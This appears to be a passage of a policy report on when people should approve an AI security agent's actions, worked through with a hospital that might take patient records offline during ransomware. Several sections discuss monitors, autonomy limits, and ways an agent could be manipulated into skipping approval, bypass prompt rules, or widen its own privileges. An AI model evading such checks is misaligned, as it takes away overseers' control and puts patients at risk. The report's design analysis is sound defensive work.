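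Each of those relays protected its own line and made things worse for the next. Hospitals could affect each other in a similar way even if their agents shared no flaws. A hospital that disconnected its records might divert ambulances to its neighbours, leaving them less able to cope if their own agents acted. After the blackout, regulators tightened the requirements for relay settings so that a heavy load would be less likely to look like a fault. They didn't require human approval for each disconnection, because a person would still have been too slow to respond to real faults.

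Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment when it can still prevent the crash, so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying. The pilot can also override it. The system has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had passed out and could not have approved the maneuver.

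A mistaken pull-up wastes a few seconds of flying, so C in the formula is tiny, while waiting can destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot. The evidence is also good, because mountains don't move and aren't disguised. The hospital's agent has neither advantage when it proposes to disconnect the record servers.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of acting on poorer evidence. The aircraft's MCAS software was meant to push the nose down if it pitched up too steeply, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A hospital's agent could behave similarly if staff reconnected the servers and it disconnected them again on the same false evidence. An automatic step therefore needs more than one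 source of evidence, and a person's decision to reverse it should hold until something new happens.

Nuclear plants deal with unreliable evidence by using a kind of k-of-n approval among instruments. In a common design, four separate channels monitor the reactor, and if any two detect a dangerous condition, the control rods drop in within seconds. A single broken sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one. This works partly because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but safe, whereas taking patient records offline can hurt people.

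Nuclear regulators also limit how early in an accident a plant's safety may depend on its operators. In several countries, including Britain and Germany, designers generally have to show that a plant would stay safe for about the first 30 minutes without any action by its operators. American practice allows shorter times for some accidents if there is evidence that the operators will meet them. Operators may act earlier, but they need that time to understand what is happening. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes, but the operators misunderstood their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut the flow, and part of the reactor's core melted.

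The hospital could set its own version of this limit by running unannounced drills at night. If two approvers sometimes need 30 minutes to answer, its plan shouldn't depend on an answer in five minutes. If ransomware could spread from radiology to the record servers in ten minutes, an automated defense has to slow it down before then without waiting for approval, even if it only blocks one workstation.

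## Accountability and the laws that require approval

Many people think a person should have to answer for an action that could harm patients, such as disconnecting the hospital's patient-record servers. This second argument for human sign-off doesn't depend on approvers catching mistakes. If the hospital's agent became so accurate that approvers added delay without improving its decisions, the reasoning so far would imply that the hospital should stop asking them, but many people would still want someone to approve the disconnection.

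### Authority, responsibility and liability

The argument for requiring human approval is that whoever decides on a serious action against people or property must have the authority to do so and must be someone others can ask to justify the decision. An AI system can't fill that role, so a person has to approve the action.

*Authority* is the right to make the decision. The duty clinical manager may have the authority to move the wards to paper records, while a technician who knows the password to the network switches has the ability to do so but not the right. *Responsibility* here means the duty to explain the decision and face criticism for it. *Liability* is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

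The duty to explain a harm and the duty to pay for it often fall on different people. If a patient is given a drug they are allergic to while the records are offline, the manager who approved the shutdown may have to explain to the family why the ward had no record of the allergy, while the hospital, as the manager's employer, would usually pay any compensation. The hospital can insure itself against the payment, but the insurer can't give the family that explanation.

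An agent can also generate an explanation, but it may not match what actually produced the decision, and dismissing or fining software would mean nothing to the family. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of blame after accidents with automated systems, accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

The argument from accountability doesn't require the approver to have better judgment than the agent, but it does require the approver to have reasons for the decision and a real chance to refuse. An analyst who approves a shutdown two seconds after the request opens is easy to identify afterward, but can only say that the agent recommended it. Inattentive approval therefore weakens this argument as well as the argument from mistakes.

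### Blaming the nearest person

Elish's main concern is that the person held responsible for a failure may have had little control over it. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The Three Mile Island accident is one of Elish's main examples. The operators did cut the flow of cooling water, but the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Plant managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish points out that "human error" usually refers to operators,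 not designers.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

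Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

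Sign-off can shift blame in the same way. In 2015, Tesla proposed that its cars would change lanes by themselves only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal. This approval would have made it harder for the driver to blame the car for a collision, though the driver could at least have checked the mirror before giving it.

These cases show that such misplaced blame happens, but not how often, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. The operators and pilots also made real mistakes. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

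Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it report that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because investigators had already found the cause when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, and partly because the technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong.

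The hospital's approver would be in a worse position than those technicians. Everyone in the building would know about the shutdown by morning, and the approval software would have a signed record that a particular analyst approved it at 03:04. It would have no record of who chose an agent that raises ten false alarms for every real attack, or who decided that one analyst was enough for the night shift. Good approval records can therefore make misplaced blame more likely, unless the hospital records those earlier decisions equally well.

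### When oversight excuses a bad system

Green (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies also make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm and shift blame from the leaders and companies behind it to the staff who operate it. One of Green's examples is an arrest in Detroit that involved face-recognition software.

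At the hospital, the first problem might begin at a purchasing meeting. A director is about to reject the agent because of its false alarms, but agrees to buy it when the vendor points out that a person will have to approve every shutdown. If the approvers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, most of the needless shutdowns will go ahead, and the hospital might never have bought the agent without the approval rule.

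Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

A hospital could follow the first part of this by testing its approvers with drills before relying on them. The public review is harder to copy, because publishing how often approvers fail, and at what hours, would help attackers. The hospital might have to show the results to a regulator instead. A long review is also risky here in a way it may not be for, say, an algorithm that decides on benefits, because attackers won't wait for it to finish.

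Green mainly argues against using human oversight as the reason to trust a system. This argument is compatible with requiring a person to approve shutdowns, as long as the hospital would be willing to defend the agent's accuracy without mentioning that person.

### Answering for limits set in advance

The argument from accountability requires someone to answer for the shutdown, but that person doesn't have to be awake when it happens. The people who set the agent's limits beforehand could be responsible instead.

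Suppose in March the hospital's board lets the agent disconnect the record servers for up to an hour if a machine that can reach them is encrypting files and a separate sensor confirms it. In November, the agent disconnects the servers at 03:02 without asking anyone, the alarm turns out to be false, and a patient receives the wrong drug. The family can ask the board why it chose an hour, whether anyone tested the sensor on backup jobs, and why the ward had no printed list of allergies.

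The board can answer these questions better than an analyst could, because its members had weeks to consider the rule, could consult the pharmacists, and had the money to fix any weaknesses they found. An analyst had only fifteen minutes, with no access to the pharmacists or the money. Electrical engineers are already held accountable in this way for the settings of the relays that disconnect power lines.

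The family might also ask why the servers went down that night, while surgeons were operating. If the board had considered operations and judged the risk acceptable, it has an answer, even if the family rejects it. If the board forgot about operations, it can be criticised for that, because anyone planning to take a hospital's records offline should think of them. But if the agent did something within its permission that nobody could reasonably have predicted, nobody had a reason for it, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

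The reply therefore works well for a narrow permission whose consequences the board can foresee, but a permission to "take any step needed to protect patient data" would make the board answerable for decisions it never considered. The reply also fails if the board approves fifty pages of settings without reading them, which is no better than an analyst clicking "yes".

Board members also can't pass on authority they don't have. They can allow the agent to disconnect the hospital's own servers, but they can't authorize it to delete files on a stranger's computer.

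### Whether several approvers share responsibility or lose it

If two people approve the shutdown, the family can ask both for their reasons, which in principle makes the hospital more accountable than if only one had approved it. But each approver may feel less responsible because of the other. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students hear what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the sound was cut off, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

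Unlike these students, approvers have been assigned the job by the hospital, which records whether they do it. The experiment is better evidence about who will answer a call at 3 a.m. than about how carefully they will judge the request. Still, when an analyst and a manager must both approve a request, each has an obvious excuse to check less because the other must approve it too.

It can also be hard to work out afterwards who was responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work Elish draws on, calls this the problem of many hands. So many programmers and executives had a part in the Therac-25 that it was difficult to hold any one of them accountable. A FROST signature would make the problem worse at the hospital, because it doesn't show who signed.

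Giving each approver a different question would probably help more. The analyst could be responsible for judging whether the evidence points to an attack, and the clinical manager for judging whether the wards can run on paper records. Neither could then claim to have left their question to the other, who was never asked it.

This makes the approvers harder to replace. Under the earlier assumptions, in which each person has an 80% chance of being reachable and wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, a 2-of-3 rule passes 85% of good requests. If the analyst and the clinical manager must both approve, only 58% pass. Giving each of them a deputy who answers when they can't be reached raises this to 83%, but the hospital needs four people on call instead of three.

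### What six cybersecurity agencies recommend

In May 2026, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability for their AI agents and to assign responsibility for any harm the agents cause.

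The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise, an agent that misread the situation could also misjudge whether its mistake was serious enough to check, and an attacker who could influence the agent could persuade it that no approval was necessary.

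The agencies suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and want a person's approval in addition to the agents' agreement when the stakes are high. They recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and by how easy they are to reverse. Their examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include system resets and deleting critical records.

At the hospital, several agents would have to agree that the attack was real before anyone got a call. This would spare the approvers some false alarms, but each extra agent could dismiss a real attack. Agreement among copies of one model would add little. The guidance doesn't specify how many people should approve, so one would be enough.

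The agencies also advise that an agent should stop in uncertain situations and hand the decision to a person. During a real attack, stopping means leaving the record servers connected. The guidance's examples of actions that need approval don't include any emergency containment steps, so it is little help to the hospital in weighing approval against delay.

Read strictly, the guidance would keep the hospital from using the agent for this purpose, because the agencies say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their advice on approving high-stakes actions. Perhaps they expect some organisations to go further than they recommend and want those organisations to have safeguards.

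All of this is guidance, not law. The document describes itself as general material rather than legal advice, and it sets no penalties. A court might still refer to it when deciding whether a hospital had taken reasonable care.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely.

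Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. For some systems, it may be enough that a person is watching and can intervene. The duty also mostly concerns how the system is designed. A provider can supply a stop button and a clear display, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will use them.

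The exception is remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is k-of-n approval with k = 2, and the word "separately" should rule out a second person simply agreeing with the first.

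The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If a stadium used such a system to spot banned fans, two people would have to confirm a match before staff turned anyone away, but police in the same city might be able to arrest someone without that check. The exception may be meant for cases when officers must act quickly, but it removes the check where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

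None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

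Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover the hospital's agent. One high-risk category is safety components in critical infrastructure, which the European Commission describes as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hospitals aren't on that list. The Act's introductory text also excludes components intended only for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, confirms that the Commission reads the category this way.

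The exclusion makes more sense for a program that scans email for viruses than for an agent that can take every patient's record offline, since losing access to those records could injure people as surely as a faulty water-pressure monitor could. The agent might still be high-risk on other grounds, for example if a manufacturer built it into a medical device. Otherwise, a European hospital that wants a person to approve the shutdown will have to set that rule itself.

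### Japan's rules for acting on other people's computers

The most serious step in the earlier table was deleting files on a server that an attacker is using. The server may belong to another victim who hasn't agreed to the deletion. In May 2025, Japan passed a law that lets its police and armed forces take such steps. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports that they may delete harmful programs from a suspected attacker's server once they detect signs of a serious attack, and that the cabinet chose 1 October 2026 as the starting date.

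The approval process has several layers. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), written by an expert who testified on the bill, describes them as follows:

| | Police | Self-Defense Forces (Japan's armed forces) |
|---|---|---|
| When they may act | Immediate action is necessary to prevent serious harm | A sophisticated foreign attack on government or critical infrastructure systems |
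| Who authorises them to act | The head of the National Police Agency designates qualified officers | The prime minister orders a response |
| Who must approve beforehand | An independent oversight commission | The same commission and the National Public Safety Commission |
| In an emergency | They may notify the commission afterwards | They may give notice afterwards |

Before acting on a computer abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister. The foundation's summary mentions no exception for emergencies.

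Ministers are also involved earlier. In its guidelines, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), Japan's National Security Council expects most of these operations to respond to campaigns, in which the same attacker repeatedly targets particular organisations or industries. The council discusses a policy for responding to the campaign so that individual operations are consistent with national security. Officials can do much of this work before anyone needs to act on a particular server.

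Japan's approval requirement fails open in an emergency. If there is no time to get the commission's approval, officers may act without it, Dark Reading also reports. A person with authority still makes the decision, because only police officers designated in advance may act. An AI system might find the server and suggest what to delete, but the officer holds the power to act and can be asked to justify using it.

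The emergency exception removes the independent check before the action. If an officer deletes the wrong program from a clinic's server, the commission can criticise the decision afterwards but can't undo the harm. An attack already in progress will nearly always seem urgent, so officers could use the exception often enough that the commission reviews most operations after they have happened. The focus on long campaigns should help, since these give officials time to ask for approval first.

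Japanese government approval also doesn't settle whether Japan may act on a computer in another country. In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, Yamaguchi (2025) notes that countries disagree about which cyber operations violate sovereignty, and that some might consider Japan's operations a violation. Japan could try to justify them as countermeasures or acts of necessity. Yamaguchi recommends preparing graduated responses for different kinds of attack, testing each measure beforehand to keep its effects within intended limits, and publishing enough information to defend the action internationally.

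A Japanese hospital has none of these powers. If its agent traced the attack to a server in another city, the hospital could report it to the police, but it would have no authority to delete the attacker's files, even if all three of its approvers signed the order.

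## Arrangements between full sign-off and full autonomy

Japan's emergency procedure, in which officers act first and notify the oversight commission afterwards, falls between requiring approval for every action and requiring it for none. A hospital can also approve rules in advance, let the agent take a small step while it asks about a larger one, make the agent's actions expire, or give people a few minutes to veto them. These arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

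### Approving rules in advance

The hospital's board can approve the agent's limits months ahead, as in the earlier example of a one-hour shutdown. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that institutions already delegate authority this way, by approving a rule instead of each decision made under it. In their scheme, an agent acts alone inside the limits, asks a person at the boundary, and must refer the decision to someone or do nothing outside them. In one of their examples, an agent may isolate a machine but not delete data.

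This arrangement avoids both the wait for an answer and the stream of requests that leads approvers to stop reading. Its weakness is that permitted steps can add up in ways nobody foresaw. Armesto and Kolb note that an institution may permit each of several steps and still forbid the combination. If the hospital lets its agent isolate any workstation for an hour, it has also let the agent isolate all four hundred at once. Ward staff would then be unable to read patient records, even though the servers were still running. The permission therefore needs a limit on the total, such as three machines an hour.

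Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose a fuller version for critical infrastructure. Their *autonomy envelope* has four parts:

- **Permitted actions**, such as isolating part of a network, rerouting traffic or slowing it down.
- **Forbidden targets**, which the system never alters automatically except under emergency authority. In a power grid, these include the protection relays.
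- **Time limits**, after which an action ends unless a person renews it.
- **A safe fallback** for when sensors fail, a constraint breaks or the system's confidence drops.

They pair the envelope with an *escalation threshold*, the level of risk, uncertainty or outside effect at which the system must ask a person. The system has to escalate and restrict its own actions if any one of these conditions holds:

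t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here t is presumably how long the system has been acting alone, and T is the limit on that time. Externality means the effect on outsiders, such as a neighbouring grid operator. Operators and regulators would set the limits. If the system crosses a limit, it either requests authorisation or switches to a mode with fewer powers.

Suppose the hospital sets T at one hour and τC at 90%. If the agent is 95% confident that ransomware is running in radiology, it can isolate one workstation for 20 minutes without approval. If that workstation also sends scans to a clinic across town, the agent needs approval because isolating it would have effects outside the hospital. The agent also needs approval to disconnect the patient-record servers, even at 99.9% confidence, because the risk is over the limit, which applies at any confidence level.

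The confidence limit is the weakest part of the rule, because the agent probably supplies the number, and an attacker may have manipulated the agent. Risk and outside effect are safer triggers, because the hospital can list in advance which machines matter and whom they serve. Software can then check the list without relying on the agent.

The agent must also be unable to override the envelope. A case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, favours building approval rules into the system over putting them in the agent's prompt, because the agent may bypass or "forget" prompt instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. At the hospital, the network switches should therefore refuse any command outside the envelope, even one the agent has classed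 as permitted.

Yazdinejad and colleagues have not tested any of this. Their power-grid scenario is invented, they give no values for the limits, and they describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. They suggest that operators measure, among other things, how often the system escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should. A hospital could count needless escalations during ordinary use, but it would need drills or later investigations to find the missed ones.

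### Does authority move to the design stage?

Yazdinejad and colleagues claim that when defences act at machine speed, people exercise their authority when the system is designed rather than when it acts. They approve the architecture and its limits, but not each response.

The claim fits a fixed playbook, since an engineer decided in advance what to do and the software only carries it out. But Yazdinejad and colleagues exclude such playbooks from their definition of agentic defence, which covers systems that choose among several responses.

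For an agent inside its envelope, the claim is about half right. At 03:02 the agent might isolate the workstation, disable the administrator's account or block an outside address. The board approved all of these months ago, but the agent chooses which one to use tonight. Part of the authority has moved to the designers and part to the agent, and the agent's share grows as the envelope widens. A board can check how much it has decided by picking the worst action the envelope allows, on the worst night, and asking whether it would defend that action to a patient's family.

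The claim is wrong above the escalation threshold, because a person still decides at the moment of action. People also decide during the incident whether to renew an expiring action.

If authority lies in the settings, whoever can change them has that authority. An engineer who can raise the risk limit can let the agent disconnect the record servers without asking anyone. Changing the settings should therefore require at least as much approval as the most serious action they could permit.

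### A small step first

The agent can also take a limited step immediately and ask for approval to go further. At the hospital, it could block traffic between radiology and the record servers while leaving every other ward connected. Slowing the attack in this way can make it worthwhile to wait for approval of the larger step, according to the earlier calculation.

But a small step may miss the attack. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a theft in November 2025 in which Sonic Labs, which runs a blockchain, froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. The freeze stopped direct transfers, but 78.5% of the funds were still lost because the attacker had used signed permissions to move them through another address that wasn't frozen. At the hospital, an intruder with an administrator's password could likewise leave radiology and log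 in from the pharmacy, so the small step should cover the stolen account as well as the workstation.

### Making actions and permissions expire

With automatic expiry, an action ends at a set time unless someone extends it. This limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices, such as a firewall rule that blocks a laboratory's results. It doesn't help much against a patient intruder, who can wait for the block to end.

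Expiry also does little to limit an action if renewal is automatic. An agent that may isolate a machine for an hour, and then immediately do so again, can isolate it indefinitely. People can also renew measures without thinking. Elem and Talmon mention Israel's general state of emergency, which the country has repeatedly renewed since 1948, partly because other laws may depend on it.

Permissions can expire as well as actions, which can leave a team unable to stop an attack. Balancer runs pools of cryptocurrency that people trade against. Its developers gave some pools an emergency pause that would stop working after a fixed period, so that users could eventually trust that nobody would interfere. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the pause had expired on one group of pools and the theft succeeded. The pause still worked on a newer group, so the team used it there and contained the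 loss.

Elem and Talmon recommend that the power to pause should end only after specific security milestones, such as a long period in which paid bug-hunters find nothing critical, and that committees with emergency powers should need regular reauthorisation. The second recommendation is more useful for a hospital, since its network will never be finished and safe. The board should have to renew the agent's permissions every six months or so, with plenty of warning. If the board forgets, the agent should go back to asking before each step rather than lose all ability to act, which staff may discover only in the middle of the night.

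### What "reversible" leaves out

Whether an agent needs approval often depends on whether the action is reversible. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, tells an operator about medium-risk ones, and needs approval for those that are high-risk or irreversible.

Reconnecting the record servers doesn't undo harm that patients suffered while the servers were disconnected, whether from the wrong drug, as in the earlier example, or from a treatment missed because test results were unavailable. Disconnecting the servers is therefore less reversible than it looks to a network engineer.

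IMDA similarly says that a database change may be hard to undo once it has created obligations to other people, such as a contract or a sale. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a small case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant working in a gym's booking system removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

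The harm done before someone reverses an action matters more than whether an undo command exists. That harm depends partly on how long the action lasts. Few people may notice two minutes without records in the middle of the night, but two hours may include a round of medication. It also depends on preparation. If every ward keeps an offline copy of allergies and current doses, refreshed each hour, the same disconnection does much less permanent harm. That copy might protect patients better than another approver would.

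Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm. For example, once an intruder has copied the patient records, the theft can't be undone. During a real attack, a rule that the agent must never do anything irreversible without approval may therefore prevent one irreversible harm only by allowing another.

### Vetoes and silence

With a *veto delay*, the agent announces an action, waits for a set time, and acts unless someone objects. ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses one for ordinary changes to its software. Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 3*, a group called the Guardians has three days to veto a change after a vote approves it. A veto takes five Guardians, and any two can extend the period to seven days. If the Guardians don't veto the change, it still needs approval from either them or a separate Security Council in the following 30 days.

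Public delays can help attackers in an emergency. ZK Nation warns that discussion, voting and compulsory waiting periods can reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. A hospital's delay would last minutes instead of days, but an intruder who could see the countdown would know exactly how long they had to encrypt the servers.

The earlier model of approvers can be used to estimate the effect of a veto delay at the hospital. Suppose each of three people has an 80% chance of being reachable, and reachable people take six minutes on average to reply. They object to 90% of needless disconnections and mistakenly object to 5% of needed ones. The agent waits five minutes for objections, and a single objection stops it.

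| Rule | Needed disconnections that go ahead | Needless disconnections that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute veto delay | 93% | 21% |
| 2-of-3 approval, with no deadline | 85% | 1.8% |

The veto delay lets through more of the disconnections the hospital needs, but it also increases the number of unneeded ones about elevenfold. That could be a good trade-off for isolating a workstation, but it is a poor one for disconnecting the record servers if most alarms are false.

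Arrangements between full sign-off and full autonomy differ in what the agent does when the human doesn't respond. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves everything to one who only observes, but the levels alone don't specify what the agent should do in that case. The three basic options are to hold the action, carry it out, or undo it if it has already been taken.

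| On silence | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false | What an intruder gains by cutting off the approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: nothing happens without approval | The attack continues | The wards keep their records | Nobody contains the attack |
| Act: the step happens unless someone objects | Containment starts after the delay | The wards lose their records | A faked alarm takes the records offline |
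| Undo: the step happens at once and ends unless someone extends it | The attack can resume at the time limit | The wards lose their records until the time limit | The intruder only has to wait |

The last column matters because an attacker can cause the silence, for example by taking down the phone system. No default is safe against every attacker, so the hospital should choose one for each kind of step. Holding is clearly right for a request to delete logs, because the deletion can wait and an intruder may want the logs gone. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the six-agency guidance on AI agents recommends quarantining such requests until a person approves them. Undoing suits the isolation of a single machine, where a mistake does little harm and shouldn't last.

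AWS advises organisations to set a timeout, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Passing the request on is good advice for the hospital, but a safe default is harder to find because neither leaving the record servers connected nor disconnecting them is safe.

### Few to pause, more to restart

A single threshold for everything treats a short pause as if it were as dangerous as a permanent change. ZKsync's Security Council has eight members and uses different thresholds for different emergency powers:

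| Action | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Freeze the network for 12 hours | 3 of 8 |
| Freeze it for 7 days | 6 of 8 |
| Unfreeze it | 6 of 8 |
| Change the software in an emergency | 6 of 8, plus 5 Guardians and 3 signers from the ZKsync Foundation |

A freeze presumably needs fewer votes because a mistaken one delays users by half a day, while a malicious change to the software could make them lose everything. If each member has an 80% chance of being reachable, at least three will be available 99.9% of the time, but at least six only about 80% of the time. The council can therefore nearly always freeze the network quickly, but may need longer to gather the votes for anything more serious.

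The council shrank from twelve members to eight after a vote in April 2026. The proposal (ZKsync Security Council, 2026) reduced the other thresholds in proportion but kept the threshold for a short freeze at three, on the grounds that a freeze should involve a minimum number of people regardless of the council's size. The proposal refers to a six-hour service level for members, presumably the time they have to respond, which would be far too slow for the hospital.

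A low threshold for pausing needs a limit on repeat freezes, or three members could keep the network frozen indefinitely. Under the current rules, once the council has used both kinds of freeze, an emergency change to the software must pass before the council can start another. In an earlier version that OpenZeppelin (2024) audited, the council had to wait three days before repeating a short freeze and two weeks before repeating a long one. Anyone could unfreeze the network when the freeze period ended.

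The hospital can copy only part of this. Pausing the record servers is itself harmful, so it isn't clearly right to make pausing easy. A high threshold for restarting also prolongs any mistaken pause. If two people must agree to reconnect the servers and one is asleep, the wards have to keep using paper records even after everyone awake knows the alarm was false. But if one person could reconnect them, an intruder with that person's key could undo the containment. A time limit on the shutdown helps because the servers eventually come back even if the second person can't be reached.

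Requiring different numbers of approvals for different steps suits the hospital better, as in the earlier suggestion of two to disconnect the servers and three to erase the backups. The agent could take a milder step without approval, such as blocking radiology from the servers for half an hour.

### Emergency powers in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance consists of lending, trading and similar services that run as programs on blockchains. Many of these services have emergency powers like ZKsync's, and their public records let researchers study how people use them. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of them, a technical flaw led to a loss that an emergency power might have limited. Someone used such a power in 130, and Elem and Talmon chose 52 cases in which they could verify the timing, the outcome and who had acted.

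They divide those with authority into three classes. A *signer set* is a fixed group of people with keys. A *delegated body* is a committee with a limited emergency mandate. *Governance* means a formal vote or broad agreement across the community.

| Who acted | Cases | Time to contain | Average containment success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
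| Delegated body | 9 | About 60–90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Governance | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The study's figures indicate that small standing groups act much faster than a community vote. They don't measure how much delay each extra approver adds, because the study didn't compare numbers of approvers, and a signer set may need one signature or several. The times also run from detection to action, so they include working out what was happening.

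The success rates are even easier to misread, because governance, the slowest class, has the highest. Its figure is based on only five cases, mostly recoveries after someone else had stopped the loss. For example, after thieves stole $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, the operators of the Sui blockchain quickly froze $162 million of it. A vote with 90.9% support then authorised the recovery. Elem and Talmon count this as governance but acknowledge that it was a hybrid. It is a good example of unequal thresholds, because a few parties could freeze the money quickly while the decision about what to do with it was put to a slower, wider vote.

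Elem and Talmon also conclude that faster intervention saves more, but their totals fit this poorly. The paper describes signer sets as dominating the value protected, yet the slower delegated bodies protected more in a quarter as many cases. Incidents were not assigned to groups at random, so the difference may only reflect which incidents each group faced.

In one result relevant to taking a small step first, actions against particular accounts or features contained 43.5% of the loss on average, compared with 40.4% for actions against a whole service or network, and they were slightly faster. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that narrow steps work better, but there is no sign here that they work worse. The result comes from finance, where people lose money and access during a pause, so it doesn't show how much harm a pause would do to hospital patients.

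### Acting now and reviewing afterwards

Some emergencies leave no time for even a short veto period. The remaining option is to let the agent or one person act and require a review afterwards. That review comes too late for anyone the action has already harmed, and it fails if nobody does it. The hospital could give reviewers 24 hours and, if they miss the deadline, suspend the agent's permission to take that kind of step alone.

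NIST's catalogue of security controls has become less definite about dual authorisation in emergencies. Revision 4, *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2013), noted that organisations "do not require dual authorization mechanisms when immediate responses are necessary" for public and environmental safety. Revision 5 (September 2020) instead tells organisations to "consider the risk" of dual authorisation in those circumstances. NIST withdrew revision 4 in September 2021, so the older sentence is no longer current guidance.

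Under the old wording, a hospital could argue that an emergency shutdown needed no second approver, but under the new wording it can require two people even in an emergency, provided it has considered what the delay might do. Both wordings are in the explanatory notes rather than the control itself. Neither covers a case like the hospital's, where acting and waiting both threaten patients.

Revision 5 is clearer about emergencies in another control, the *audited override*, which lets authorised people bypass normal access rules while the system keeps a record. Revision 4 included this control but didn't explain when to use it. Revision 5 adds that an override may be needed when human life is in danger or an event threatens an organisation's critical work. The organisation defines the conditions beforehand and decides who may use the override.

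For the hospital, the override may be most useful after the servers are offline. If a patient is deteriorating and the ward urgently needs their history, the duty clinical manager, acting alone, could open a read-only copy and explain why the next morning. This would prevent some of the shutdown's irreversible harm without reconnecting the network.

### The hospital's policy

The table below combines these arrangements. The three approvers are the on-call security analyst, the IT operations manager and the duty clinical manager, and their approvals must pass the usual checks. The times are illustrative, and a real hospital should base its own on night-time drills.

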